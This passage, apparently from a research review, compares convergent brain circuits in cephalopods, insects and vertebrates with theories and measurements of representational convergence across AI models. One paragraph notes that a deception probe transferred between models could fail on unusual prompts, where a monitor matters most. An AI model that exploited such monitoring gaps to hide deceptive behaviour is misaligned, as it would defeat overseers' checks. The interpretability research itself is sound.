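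How much of this is convergence depends on what the common ancestors had. Styfhals, Zolotarov and colleagues (2022), in *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain*, measured gene activity in about 17,000 cells from newly hatched octopuses and found that vertical lobe cells resemble the Kenyon cells of flies. So the octopus and the fly may have inherited part of the circuit. But they are more closely related to each other than to vertebrates, so we can infer little about the cerebellum from this resemblance. Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, report that nervous systems became centralised at least five separate times, which suggests that complex brain centres evolved separately. They also describe the rival view, that these centres share inherited molecular machinery and that simpler relatives lost theirs. Similar gene activity can't show which view is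 right, since cells that evolved separately may use the same genes for the same job.

### How far cephalopod cognition matches

The best behavioural evidence comes from cuttlefish rather than octopuses. In one experiment, cuttlefish could eat a piece of cooked prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. Some waited up to 130 seconds, about as long as apes, parrots and corvids wait in similar tests. When the shrimp was visible but never became available, they stopped waiting almost immediately, so they weren't just slow to attack.

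Cuttlefish also adjust their foraging according to what they last ate, where they ate it and how long ago. Psychologists call this "episodic-like" memory because it resembles human memory of particular events but doesn't show that the animal relives them. Cuttlefish can also recall whether they saw or smelled an item. Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2023), in *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*, report that octopuses differ on an episodic-like memory task, where they seem to track the order of events rather than the time elapsed. Even two cephalopods may therefore represent the same problem in different ways.

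Other abilities are missing or unproven. No cephalopod has passed the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its body. Common octopuses explored such marks, but they also did so without a mirror, probably because they could feel or smell them. The test may be poorly suited to solitary animals, so failing it doesn't prove much. Schnell and colleagues found no experimental evidence that cephalopods understand what others see or think. The day octopus hunts alongside reef fish and appears to cooperate with them, but it could simply have learned to respond to a signal from the fish.

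A similar caution applies to much of the octopus's reputation for cleverness. *How intelligent is a cephalopod? (2020)* argues that flexible behaviour alone is not evidence of complex cognition, because simpler mechanisms can produce it. The comparisons with cuttlefish are better controlled, but they cover only behaviour and include nothing like the recordings that showed crow and monkey neurons with similar tuning to number.

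Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and doubt that cognition is a general capacity that could evolve in either an ape or an octopus, because the way an animal senses and moves shapes what it learns and how. They cite experiments in which babies failed a test of whether they remember a hidden object, then passed it when researchers put weights on their arms. This shows that a score can depend on the body, but not that the babies had no internal representation of the object. Their more modest point, that similar behaviour needn't come from similar processes, is convincing on its own.

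### What natural experiments can prove

Evolution has produced complex cognition only a few times, under uncontrolled conditions. Researchers also choose which animals to study for their cleverness, so a feature that crows, apes and octopuses share may be necessary for intelligence or just common among animals. Fruit flies also have the spread-then-gather circuit, for example, so it can't explain why an octopus is cleverer than a fly. The circuit seems to be useful for learning associations in general.

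Less capable relatives help separate these possibilities. Nautiluses are cephalopods with simpler brains and no obvious region for learning and memory. They can still learn, but they don't seem to remember for more than a day, whereas octopuses and cuttlefish remember for weeks. We would expect this if the vertical lobe matters for lasting memory, although nautiluses differ from octopuses in many other ways.

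Researchers also choose which features to compare. The octopus's eye is well known for resembling the vertebrate eye, with a lens and a retina, but the octopus's motor system gets less attention. Mammals have a map of the body in the part of the cortex that controls movement. Electrical stimulation of the octopus's higher motor centres has revealed no such map, though there may be a partial one lower down for controlling the skin. Barton and Barrett add that psychologists mostly look for abilities they know from humans. People describe crows as "feathered apes", for example, but don't judge apes by how much they resemble crows.

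All of these animals also use neurons. Octopus neurons communicate with glutamate, acetylcholine, GABA, serotonin and dopamine, as vertebrate neurons do. Comparing animals can therefore show how much the arrangement of neurons can vary, but not what would happen if brains were built from another kind of basic unit.

They also live in the same physical world. Any eye with a single lens is subject to spherical aberration, the blur caused when light passing through the edge of the lens focuses at a different point from light passing through the centre. Vertebrate and octopus eyes share several features that reduce it. Insect eyes instead have many small lenses, which give a less sharp image but a wider view and better detection of movement. So even where physics limits the possible designs, it may leave more than one.

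Some people think birds and mammals shouldn't count as separate cases of intelligence evolving. They argue that intelligence is useful mainly when an animal's competitors, predators and prey are intelligent too. Birds and mammals have lived alongside each other throughout their history, so a single arms race may have made both more intelligent. One reply is that mammals also competed with many animals that never became especially clever, and that competition within a species or between close relatives probably matters more than competition between a crow and a monkey.

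The objection still partly applies to octopuses. The zoologist Andrew Packard argued in 1972 that competition with fish shaped modern cephalopods. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, suggest that losing the shell exposed cephalopods to many more predators. They also point out that cephalopods grow quickly, die young and have simple social lives, unlike most clever vertebrates. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, but no link between brain size and sociality. The data are correlational, but they fit the idea that cephalopods became clever for different reasons from primates.

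The one-case objection is mainly about how often intelligence evolves. An arms race could explain why both crows and monkeys became clever, but it wouldn't explain why their neurons encode number similarly. Common ancestry is the more serious problem when asking whether different systems arrive at the same internal workings.

### Contingency and convergence

Biologists have long argued about how repeatable evolution is. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed roughly 500 million years old that includes many strange animals with no obvious living descendants. He thought luck had largely decided which lineages survived, so a replay would produce very different animals and probably nothing like human intelligence.

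Simon Conway Morris, who had done much of the work on those fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of examples of convergence, from eyes to societies. He argued that only a few solutions work, that evolution would keep finding them, and that something like a human was close to inevitable on a planet like Earth.

The philosopher Russell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that repeated evolution of a trait is good evidence against Gould only when the lineages had different starting materials. Two lineages may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery, which made that trait easy to produce. Gould could accept this, because a replay of evolution might have produced different machinery, and the trait might then not have reappeared.

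Suppose ten different circuits would do a certain job equally well. If three lineages each evolve one at random, the chance that all three will match is 1 in 100. If inherited machinery gives one of the circuits a 70% chance in each lineage, the chance of a three-way match rises to about 34%, even though the other nine would still work just as well. The more inherited machinery the lineages share, the weaker a match is as evidence that few circuits could do the job.

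Powell partly agrees with each of them. Gould may be right about body plans, but Powell thinks cognition is a plausible exception, because it arose in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods from very different bodies. By this standard, the octopus is better evidence of convergence than the crow, because the similar circuits of birds and mammals draw on many of the same inherited cell types and so look more like repetition from shared materials.

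### One function, many physical bases

Philosophers have a related dispute about "multiple realisability", the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that if both octopuses and people feel pain, then pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because their brains are so different.

Lawrence Shapiro objected in 2004 that the standard version of the thesis allows far too many possibilities. A corkscrew can pull, push, suck or twist the cork out, but few other methods will work. Shapiro likewise expected mental functions to have a "handful" of possible physical bases rather than hundreds or thousands. In a 2016 book, he and Thomas Polger went further and rejected nearly all the standard biological examples, including the different forebrains of birds and mammals.

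Mallatt and Feinberg prefer Shapiro's earlier position. They argue that consciousness evolved three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, and that all three groups share features such as elaborate senses, layered processing and large memory regions. However, they count an animal as conscious only if it builds detailed sensory maps and can learn in complex ways from reward and punishment, and any animal that does both must have good senses and memory. They also list neural coding of good and bad as a shared feature, but acknowledge that nobody has looked for the relevant circuits in cephalopods. The shared features are therefore weaker evidence for convergence than the length of the list suggests.

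Much of the disagreement is about how much detail to include when describing the circuits. The vertical lobe and the mushroom body are the same circuit in a coarse description, since both spread a signal out and then gather it, but they differ at the level of cells because a Kenyon cell combines inputs and a simple amacrine cell doesn't. When the comparison has a practical purpose, the right level of detail can depend on that purpose. For example, a neuroscientist who searched for single middle-layer cells that respond to combinations would find them in a fly but not in an octopus, even if both animals had learned the same association.

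### From animals to AI models

That last point also applies to AI. Two models might follow the same overall plan while one uses a single component for a step that the other spreads over hundreds. A method that works at the level of the plan could succeed on both, but a method that looks for the single component could fail on the model that lacks it. The warning about ancestry applies too, except that shared training data takes the place of some of the shared genes.

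The reasons animals converge carry over less well, because evolution works under limits that training doesn't share. One limit is the energy needed to build and run nerve fibres, which leads natural selection to favour short ones. Mallatt and Feinberg cite simulations in which keeping this energy use low produces modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few outside it. Ordinary training of a neural network doesn't penalise long connections between units. Computation costs money, but that mostly affects which architecture a developer chooses, as with the cheaper layers in hybrid models, rather than which connections the model learns.

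Animals' bodies also limit how far the evidence from them applies to AI models. An octopus has to control eight boneless arms, which may be why so many of its neurons are in them. A language model trained on text has no limbs to control.

Brains also have to work while they grow. An octopus hatches with about 200,000 brain cells and has about 200 million as an adult, and it has to find food and avoid predators throughout. A circuit of simple, repeated units might suit that kind of growth. Developers usually fix a model's size before training and don't need the model to do anything useful until training is well under way. If some of the similarities between animal brains exist because of limits like these, there is no reason to expect the same similarities between AI models.

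## Theoretical reasons for and against convergence

AI models do not face the limits that energy and bodies place on brains, so any reason to expect them to converge has to come from their tasks, their data and the way training searches for solutions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose three such reasons in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that networks with different training data and objectives are approaching the same statistical model of reality. A photograph of a street and a sentence about it come from the same events, so a vision model and a language model that learn enough about those events should relate them to one another in the same way.

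### Three pressures towards a shared representation

Models trained on many tasks are under pressure to converge because every training example and task rules out some representations, leaving fewer to choose from. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on whether the picture contains wheels, but one that must also judge distances and read road signs can't. The argument assumes that tasks constrain a network's internal representations as well as its outputs, and that the models face largely the same tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover special-purpose systems, since a program that predicts protein structures may share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

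Increasing model size could also make models converge. If a task has a single best representation, two small models may both fall short of it and settle on different approximations, while two large models can both reach it, even if their architectures differ. This assumes that such a representation exists and that training finds it, but training can fail to find it even when the model is large enough to contain it.

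Size also works against convergence, because a bigger model has more ways to fit the same data, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues' argument therefore also relies on training favouring simple solutions. Developers encourage this, for example by penalising large weights, but networks tend towards simple solutions even without such measures. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) traces how learning from one example changes a model's predictions on others, and uses this to explain why networks learn simple, structured mappings faster than irregular ones.

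However, what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. Copying a word from ten thousand tokens back is easy for a model with attention but much harder for a state-space model, because its state has a fixed size. A bias towards simplicity could therefore push the two architectures towards different solutions.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. The world is a series of discrete events, and each model sees a recording of them, such as pixels or words. The model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. With enough data and capacity, the best it can do is give observations a and b vectors that satisfy

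f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a,b) is the probability of drawing a and b as a nearby pair. If each has probability 0.1 and the pair has probability 0.04, the ratio is 4, so the two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance. A one-to-one recording doesn't change any of these probabilities, so an image model and a text model would arrive at the same inner products.

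Real recordings don't correspond one-to-one with the events they record. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from one of the paper's reviewers. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two such recordings share would limit how similar their representations can become. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

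### Harder tasks and fewer mechanisms

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins made a related argument in 2024 to explain why networks trained on tasks such as recognising images come to resemble parts of the brain. Their "contravariance principle" holds that, for a network of a given size, the solutions to a hard task vary less than the solutions to an easy one. Harder tests narrow the set of possible mechanisms but don't necessarily reduce it to one. In the earlier example of the three cash registers, totals above 99 rule out the register that relies on a stored table, but no total, however large, rules out either of the other two.

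Cao and Yamins left "hard" and "vary" undefined. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems by comparing two kinds of match between layers. Two layers match linearly if a fixed linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one layer's activity into the other's. They match unit by unit if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from scale. Unit-by-unit matching is much stricter, but for hard tasks it follows from linear matching.

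The reason lies in the nonlinear units. A common kind, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a graph of its output has a kink at zero. Linear maps can neither create a kink nor remove one. If two networks match linearly both before and after a layer of such units, their kinks must fall in the same places, and so the units themselves must correspond. This applies only to units that the task makes use of. If any solution needs at least m units in a layer of d, then

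share of matched units ≥ m / d.

If a task requires 600 units and a layer has 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's units must have a counterpart in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi use m to measure how hard a task is.

A further theorem assumes only that two networks' outputs match linearly, then works backwards. If the networks disagreed at an earlier layer, and the task needed the nonlinear units there, the disagreement would generally grow on its way to the output. So if the outputs match, the layer before must match too, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer. The theorem requires every layer to be "minimal", with no redundant units. It also has exceptions, such as stacks of layers that together do nothing, which a network could contain at any depth without affecting its output. Randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one of these exceptions, but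 trained weights aren't random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work whether training tends towards them.

Minimality is the more doubtful assumption. Yamins and Nayebi point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the models use most of their extra units, but this evidence is indirect. Yamins and Nayebi also speculate that brains are minimal because spare neurons waste energy. If so, the assumption is safer for brains than for AI models.

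In transformers, the unit-by-unit result holds inside the MLPs and, in a modified form, for attention heads. Only the linear match holds for the residual stream, so its individual coordinates may not correspond even if the MLP units match well.

### Identical outputs and the final layer

One theorem about language models assumes nothing about any layer below the last. A language model turns a text x into a final vector f(x) of M numbers. It also has a vector g(y), again of M numbers, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

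p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)),

where the sum runs over every token z. Now take two models, (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂), with the same M, and suppose they assign the same probabilities to every token after every text. Their final vectors must then be linear transformations of each other, for the following reasons:

1. Choose a reference token y₀ and divide p(y|x) by p(y₀|x). The sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
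2. The two models agree on the left-hand side, so f₁(x)·(g₁(y) − g₁(y₀)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(y) − g₂(y₀)) for every x and y.
3. Choose M other tokens whose difference vectors g₁(y) − g₁(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the rest. Make them the columns of a matrix L₁, and make the second model's difference vectors for the same tokens the columns of L₂. The M equations from step 2 become L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
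4. L₁ has independent columns, so it has an inverse. Therefore f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ. Only token vectors went into A, so the same matrix works for every text.
5. Suppose the texts are also varied enough that the differences f₁(x) − f₁(x₀) from some reference text x₀ reach all M dimensions. Then A can't squash anything into fewer dimensions, which means it has an inverse too and the translation works in both directions.

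*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this result. It uses the term "diversity condition" for the variety that steps 3 and 5 require. Real models easily have enough tokens to meet this condition. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions.

For example, let M be 2, and let the vocabulary be "the", "cat" and "dog", with "the" as the reference. The difference vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. Suppose that after some text the log-ratios are 2 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The first model's final vector must then be (2, 3), and the second's must be (1, 2), since (1, 2)·(2, 0) = 2 and (1, 2)·(1, 1) = 3. The matrix A, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), turns (1, 2) into (2, 3). The same matrix converts the second model's final vector into the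 first's for any other text.

In principle, therefore, if a linear probe can read a property from one model's final vectors, another linear probe can read it from the other model's. This holds whether the function f comes from a transformer, a state-space model or a lookup table, provided the last step has the form above.

The theorem is so general because it covers only the final vector, a small part of the model. Step 1 shows that this vector is the log-probabilities written in other coordinates, so two models with identical outputs could hardly have very different final vectors. The theorem does not limit how each model computes that vector.

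### When the outputs are only nearly equal

No two separately trained models give identical probabilities, so the practical question is how close the probabilities must be for the models' final vectors to be linearly related. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under the first model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the final vectors remain far from linearly related.

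They start with a model whose token vectors all have the same length and build a second by shuffling which token gets which vector. They then move each text vector so that it keeps the same angle to the vector of its most likely token. As they lengthen the token vectors, both models become more confident in the same top choices and the KL divergence between their predictions shrinks, but the two arrangements of vectors stay as different as before. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two sets of text vectors, which would be 1 if they were linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

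The KL divergence barely reflects the difference because it gives almost no weight to improbable tokens. If one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, that adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, and the proof above treats a difference in an improbable token's log-ratio like any other.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffling in real image classifiers. In one training run the network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses, although the two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). These networks had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, far fewer than usual. The KL divergence between the two networks was also above 1, so their outputs weren't close. The example shows that models with equal scores can have different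 representations, but it doesn't show that this happens in practice when their outputs are nearly equal.

The guarantee holds again if outputs are compared more strictly. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and tokens. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00007 for vectors of 7,168 numbers, the width of Kimi K3's residual stream. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead compares the models' logits, the raw scores f(x)·g(y). That distance is zero exactly when the representations are linearly equivalent, and otherwise it limits how dissimilar they can be. The theorem therefore extends to models whose outputs match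 only approximately, but they must also agree closely on improbable tokens, which ordinary training does little to encourage.

### Middle layers and hidden states

Researchers often attach probes and steering vectors to middle layers, which the theorem doesn't reach. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to them by adding a condition on the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the output. It must not stretch or shrink the distance between nearby vectors by more than a factor of 1 + L. If training also fixes the outputs, then two runs of the same model give the same vectors at the chosen layer, apart from a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

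ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01, and 1.73 when L is 1, which lets distances double or halve.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test. It also seems not to describe layers that discard information well, and a classifier must discard information to give different photographs of dogs the same label. Even where the condition holds, agreement between runs doesn't show that the models have found the true factors behind the data. Nelson and colleagues call this agreement "statistical" identifiability. Finding the true factors would be "structural" identifiability, and proving it takes further assumptions about how the world generates the data.

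Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks, without reference to layers, whether two models of the same environment must have similar hidden states. A transducer receives an action, emits an observation and moves to a new hidden state. One example alternates between emitting 0 and 1 while the input is "continue" and stays in its current state when the input is "stay". It needs only two hidden states. A redundant version uses four, but merging them in pairs gives the two-state version. If every transducer with roughly the same behaviour could be simplified in this way to roughly the same minimal one, that would be a form of convergence.

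Cifuentes proves that this fails for transducers in general, because some simple behaviours have implementations with no approximate mapping between them. It holds for two restricted kinds, predictive and linear. In predictive transducers, the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. Linear transducers use vectors as states and update them with linear maps. For minimal linear transducers, the error in the mapping grows only in proportion to the difference in behaviour. Applying these results to AI models requires assuming that the models contain minimal transducers of one of these kinds. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly support this assumption for the predictive kind, but knows of none that have found the linear kind.

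### Translating between two agents' concepts

The results so far compare vectors or states. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents can translate each other's concepts, whatever the agents are made of. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between them with a hidden, or "latent", variable of their own. Alice's latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

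- **Mediation:** given the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature satisfies both conditions, at least approximately, in a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once Alice knows the temperature, she learns nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other.

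If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's must be a function of Bob's. Mediation means that Bob's latent captures all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Alice can work out her latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob might choose a useless latent, such as a complete copy of X₁, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can then be translated only if it is a function of X₁. Bob might instead have copied X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

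Real variables satisfy the conditions only roughly, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate the cost. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, both in bits. Someone who knows Bob's latent is then left with at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything. Bob's latent is the exact bias, which satisfies mediation perfectly. Alice's is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, except when the coin is close to fair, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess.

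The guarantee has limits that matter for interpretability. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. The theorem shows only that some function translates Bob's latent into Alice's, and that function could be very complicated. For example, Bob's latent might contain the temperature in a scrambled form that no linear probe would detect. The theorem also does not show that a trained network has variables that satisfy mediation, although Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to tend towards natural latents.

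### The same output from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture in very different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Because the inputs form a flat grid, the activity of every hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture, so a researcher can see how the network builds the final image.

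The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. One lineage produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard training method.

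The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing single weights in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation" because they split one concept into disconnected pieces and mix unrelated concepts together. The difference remained when they looked at other coordinates and changed the weights in random directions. They did this to check whether the trained network only appears disordered because its clean features lie in rotated coordinates.

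Since both networks have the same architecture, the experiment shows that the training procedure alone can produce different internals. However, drawing one skull is an easy task for a network of this size, and the contravariance principle predicts that internals will vary most on easy tasks. The experiment also compares gradient descent with human-guided evolution, so it doesn't show how much two networks trained by gradient descent would differ. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a vast number of skulls might learn the symmetry.

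Their evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 got both right, which is consistent with either a single procedure for adding or separate procedures that cover more cases than GPT-3's did.

Later work points in both directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers tend to learn factored representations when the data allow them. Its experiments use artificial sequences with independent hidden parts. In one set, tracking every combination of parts jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes 10. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) follows Kumar and colleagues in treating fracture as a typical result of ordinary training, and adds a second objective to encourage regular internal patterns. If fracture is common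 in large models, Yamins and Nayebi's backward argument is much weaker, because fractured models contain several copies of the same computation, which minimality excludes.

Other differences between networks don't affect what they compute. Two units in a layer can be swapped, along with their connections, and a layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways. The weights into a ReLU unit can be doubled if the weights out of it are halved. In attention, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix B and every key by (Bᵀ)⁻¹ leaves all the scores unchanged. These symmetries prevent researchers from comparing weights directly. Reordering or rescaling units would not turn the trained skull network into the evolved one.

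### Inputs outside the training data

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ when someone intervenes on the system, for example by changing one variable and leaving the rest alone.

The linear theorem has the same limitation. If two models agree on a sufficiently varied set of texts, the matrix A translates between them on those texts, but the theorem guarantees nothing where their outputs differ. A deception probe moved to a new model using A could work on all the usual test prompts and still fail on an unusual prompt where the two models behave differently, which is where a monitor is most useful.

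Huh and colleagues expect this problem to shrink, because a model trained on the entire internet and every scientific measurement would have few ways left to differ. Kumar and colleagues reply that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, so they expect fractured representations to persist there.

### Architecture, goals and values

The theorems differ in what they require of the two models and in what they then show to match:

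| Result | What the two models must share | What then matches |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | One-to-one recordings of the same events and a contrastive objective | Inner products between inputs |
| *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* | Identical outputs, the same final step and vectors of the same width | Final vectors, up to a linear map |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Identical predictions about two variables, with latents that satisfy mediation | Natural latents, up to some function |
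| Cifuentes | Similar behaviour and minimal transducers of a restricted kind | Hidden states, approximately |
| Nelson and colleagues | The same model design, with later layers that barely distort distances | Middle-layer vectors, up to rotation and a small error |
| Yamins and Nayebi | Similar layered architectures without redundant units | Individual units |

Only the results of Nelson and colleagues and of Yamins and Nayebi depend directly on architecture, and they also describe a network's internals in the most depth. The others would apply equally to a transformer and a state-space model, but they cover only inputs, outputs or abstract variables. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect a final-layer probe to transfer between architectures, but almost none to expect the same circuits in both.

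None of these results concerns goals or values. The pressures that Huh and colleagues describe shape how a model represents the world, and the same representation can serve opposite goals. A chess program trained to win and one trained to lose both need to represent which pieces are under attack. A probe for threats to the queen might well carry over from one to the other, even though one program protects its queen and the other gives it away. Similarly, two language models could share a concept of honesty, which would help researchers find it in both, and still differ in how honest they are.

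## Measured similarity among released models and between models and brains

Theory doesn't settle how similar trained models are, so researchers have measured it. They give two models the same inputs and record the vector each model produces for each input. The two models' coordinates may not correspond, so the researchers compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another.

### Two measures of similarity

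**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** measures how far two models agree on which inputs belong close together. For each of n inputs, a researcher lists the k inputs whose vectors lie nearest to it in model A, and does the same in model B. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the inputs. Suppose there are five inputs, and each model places them along a line at these positions:

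| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

With k = 1, the dog, the cat and the truck each have the same nearest neighbour in both models. The horse's nearest neighbour is the cat in A and the car in B, and the car's is the truck in A and the horse in B. The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. With k = 2, only one of the horse's two neighbours differs between the models, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.9.

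Unrelated models would sometimes agree by chance. If B's lists were random, each of A's neighbours would appear on the matching list with probability k/(n − 1), because each list holds k of the n − 1 other inputs. That is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. If we rescale the scores so that chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, they become 0.47 for k = 1 and 0.8 for k = 2. The two models therefore agree more on broad groupings than on exact neighbours, and a larger k makes high scores easier to get.

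**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** also takes into account how similar the inputs are. ("Alignment" in the name just means similarity.) For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector and then tabulates the inner product of every pair of inputs. If K is model A's table and L is model B's,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, so rotating a model's vectors or scaling them all equally doesn't change the score. In the example it is 0.89, mostly because both models put the animals on one side and the vehicles on the other. A related measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks all the pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings.

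### The 2024 result

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that different networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues supported it with both theory and measurements. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

Their better-known result compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's representation and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's. The score measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models, even though many of the vision models had never been trained on text.

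The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

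One reason is width, because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with very many dimensions. Both models' CKA tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so the two tables match regardless of the inputs. The chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. Nearest-neighbour overlap mostly avoids this because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on width.

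The other reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the threshold τ at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. A raw score s is then corrected to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29.

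Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The distances to shared neighbours also did not match across models. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which inputs are near which.

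*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper, likewise holds that the link between performance and similarity is limited to nearest-neighbour overlap. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They point out that overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length of links. The score is the share of links that the two networks have in common. In the example above, both networks link dog with cat, horse with car, and car with truck, but A links the horse to the cat and B links it to the dog, so the score is 3/4.

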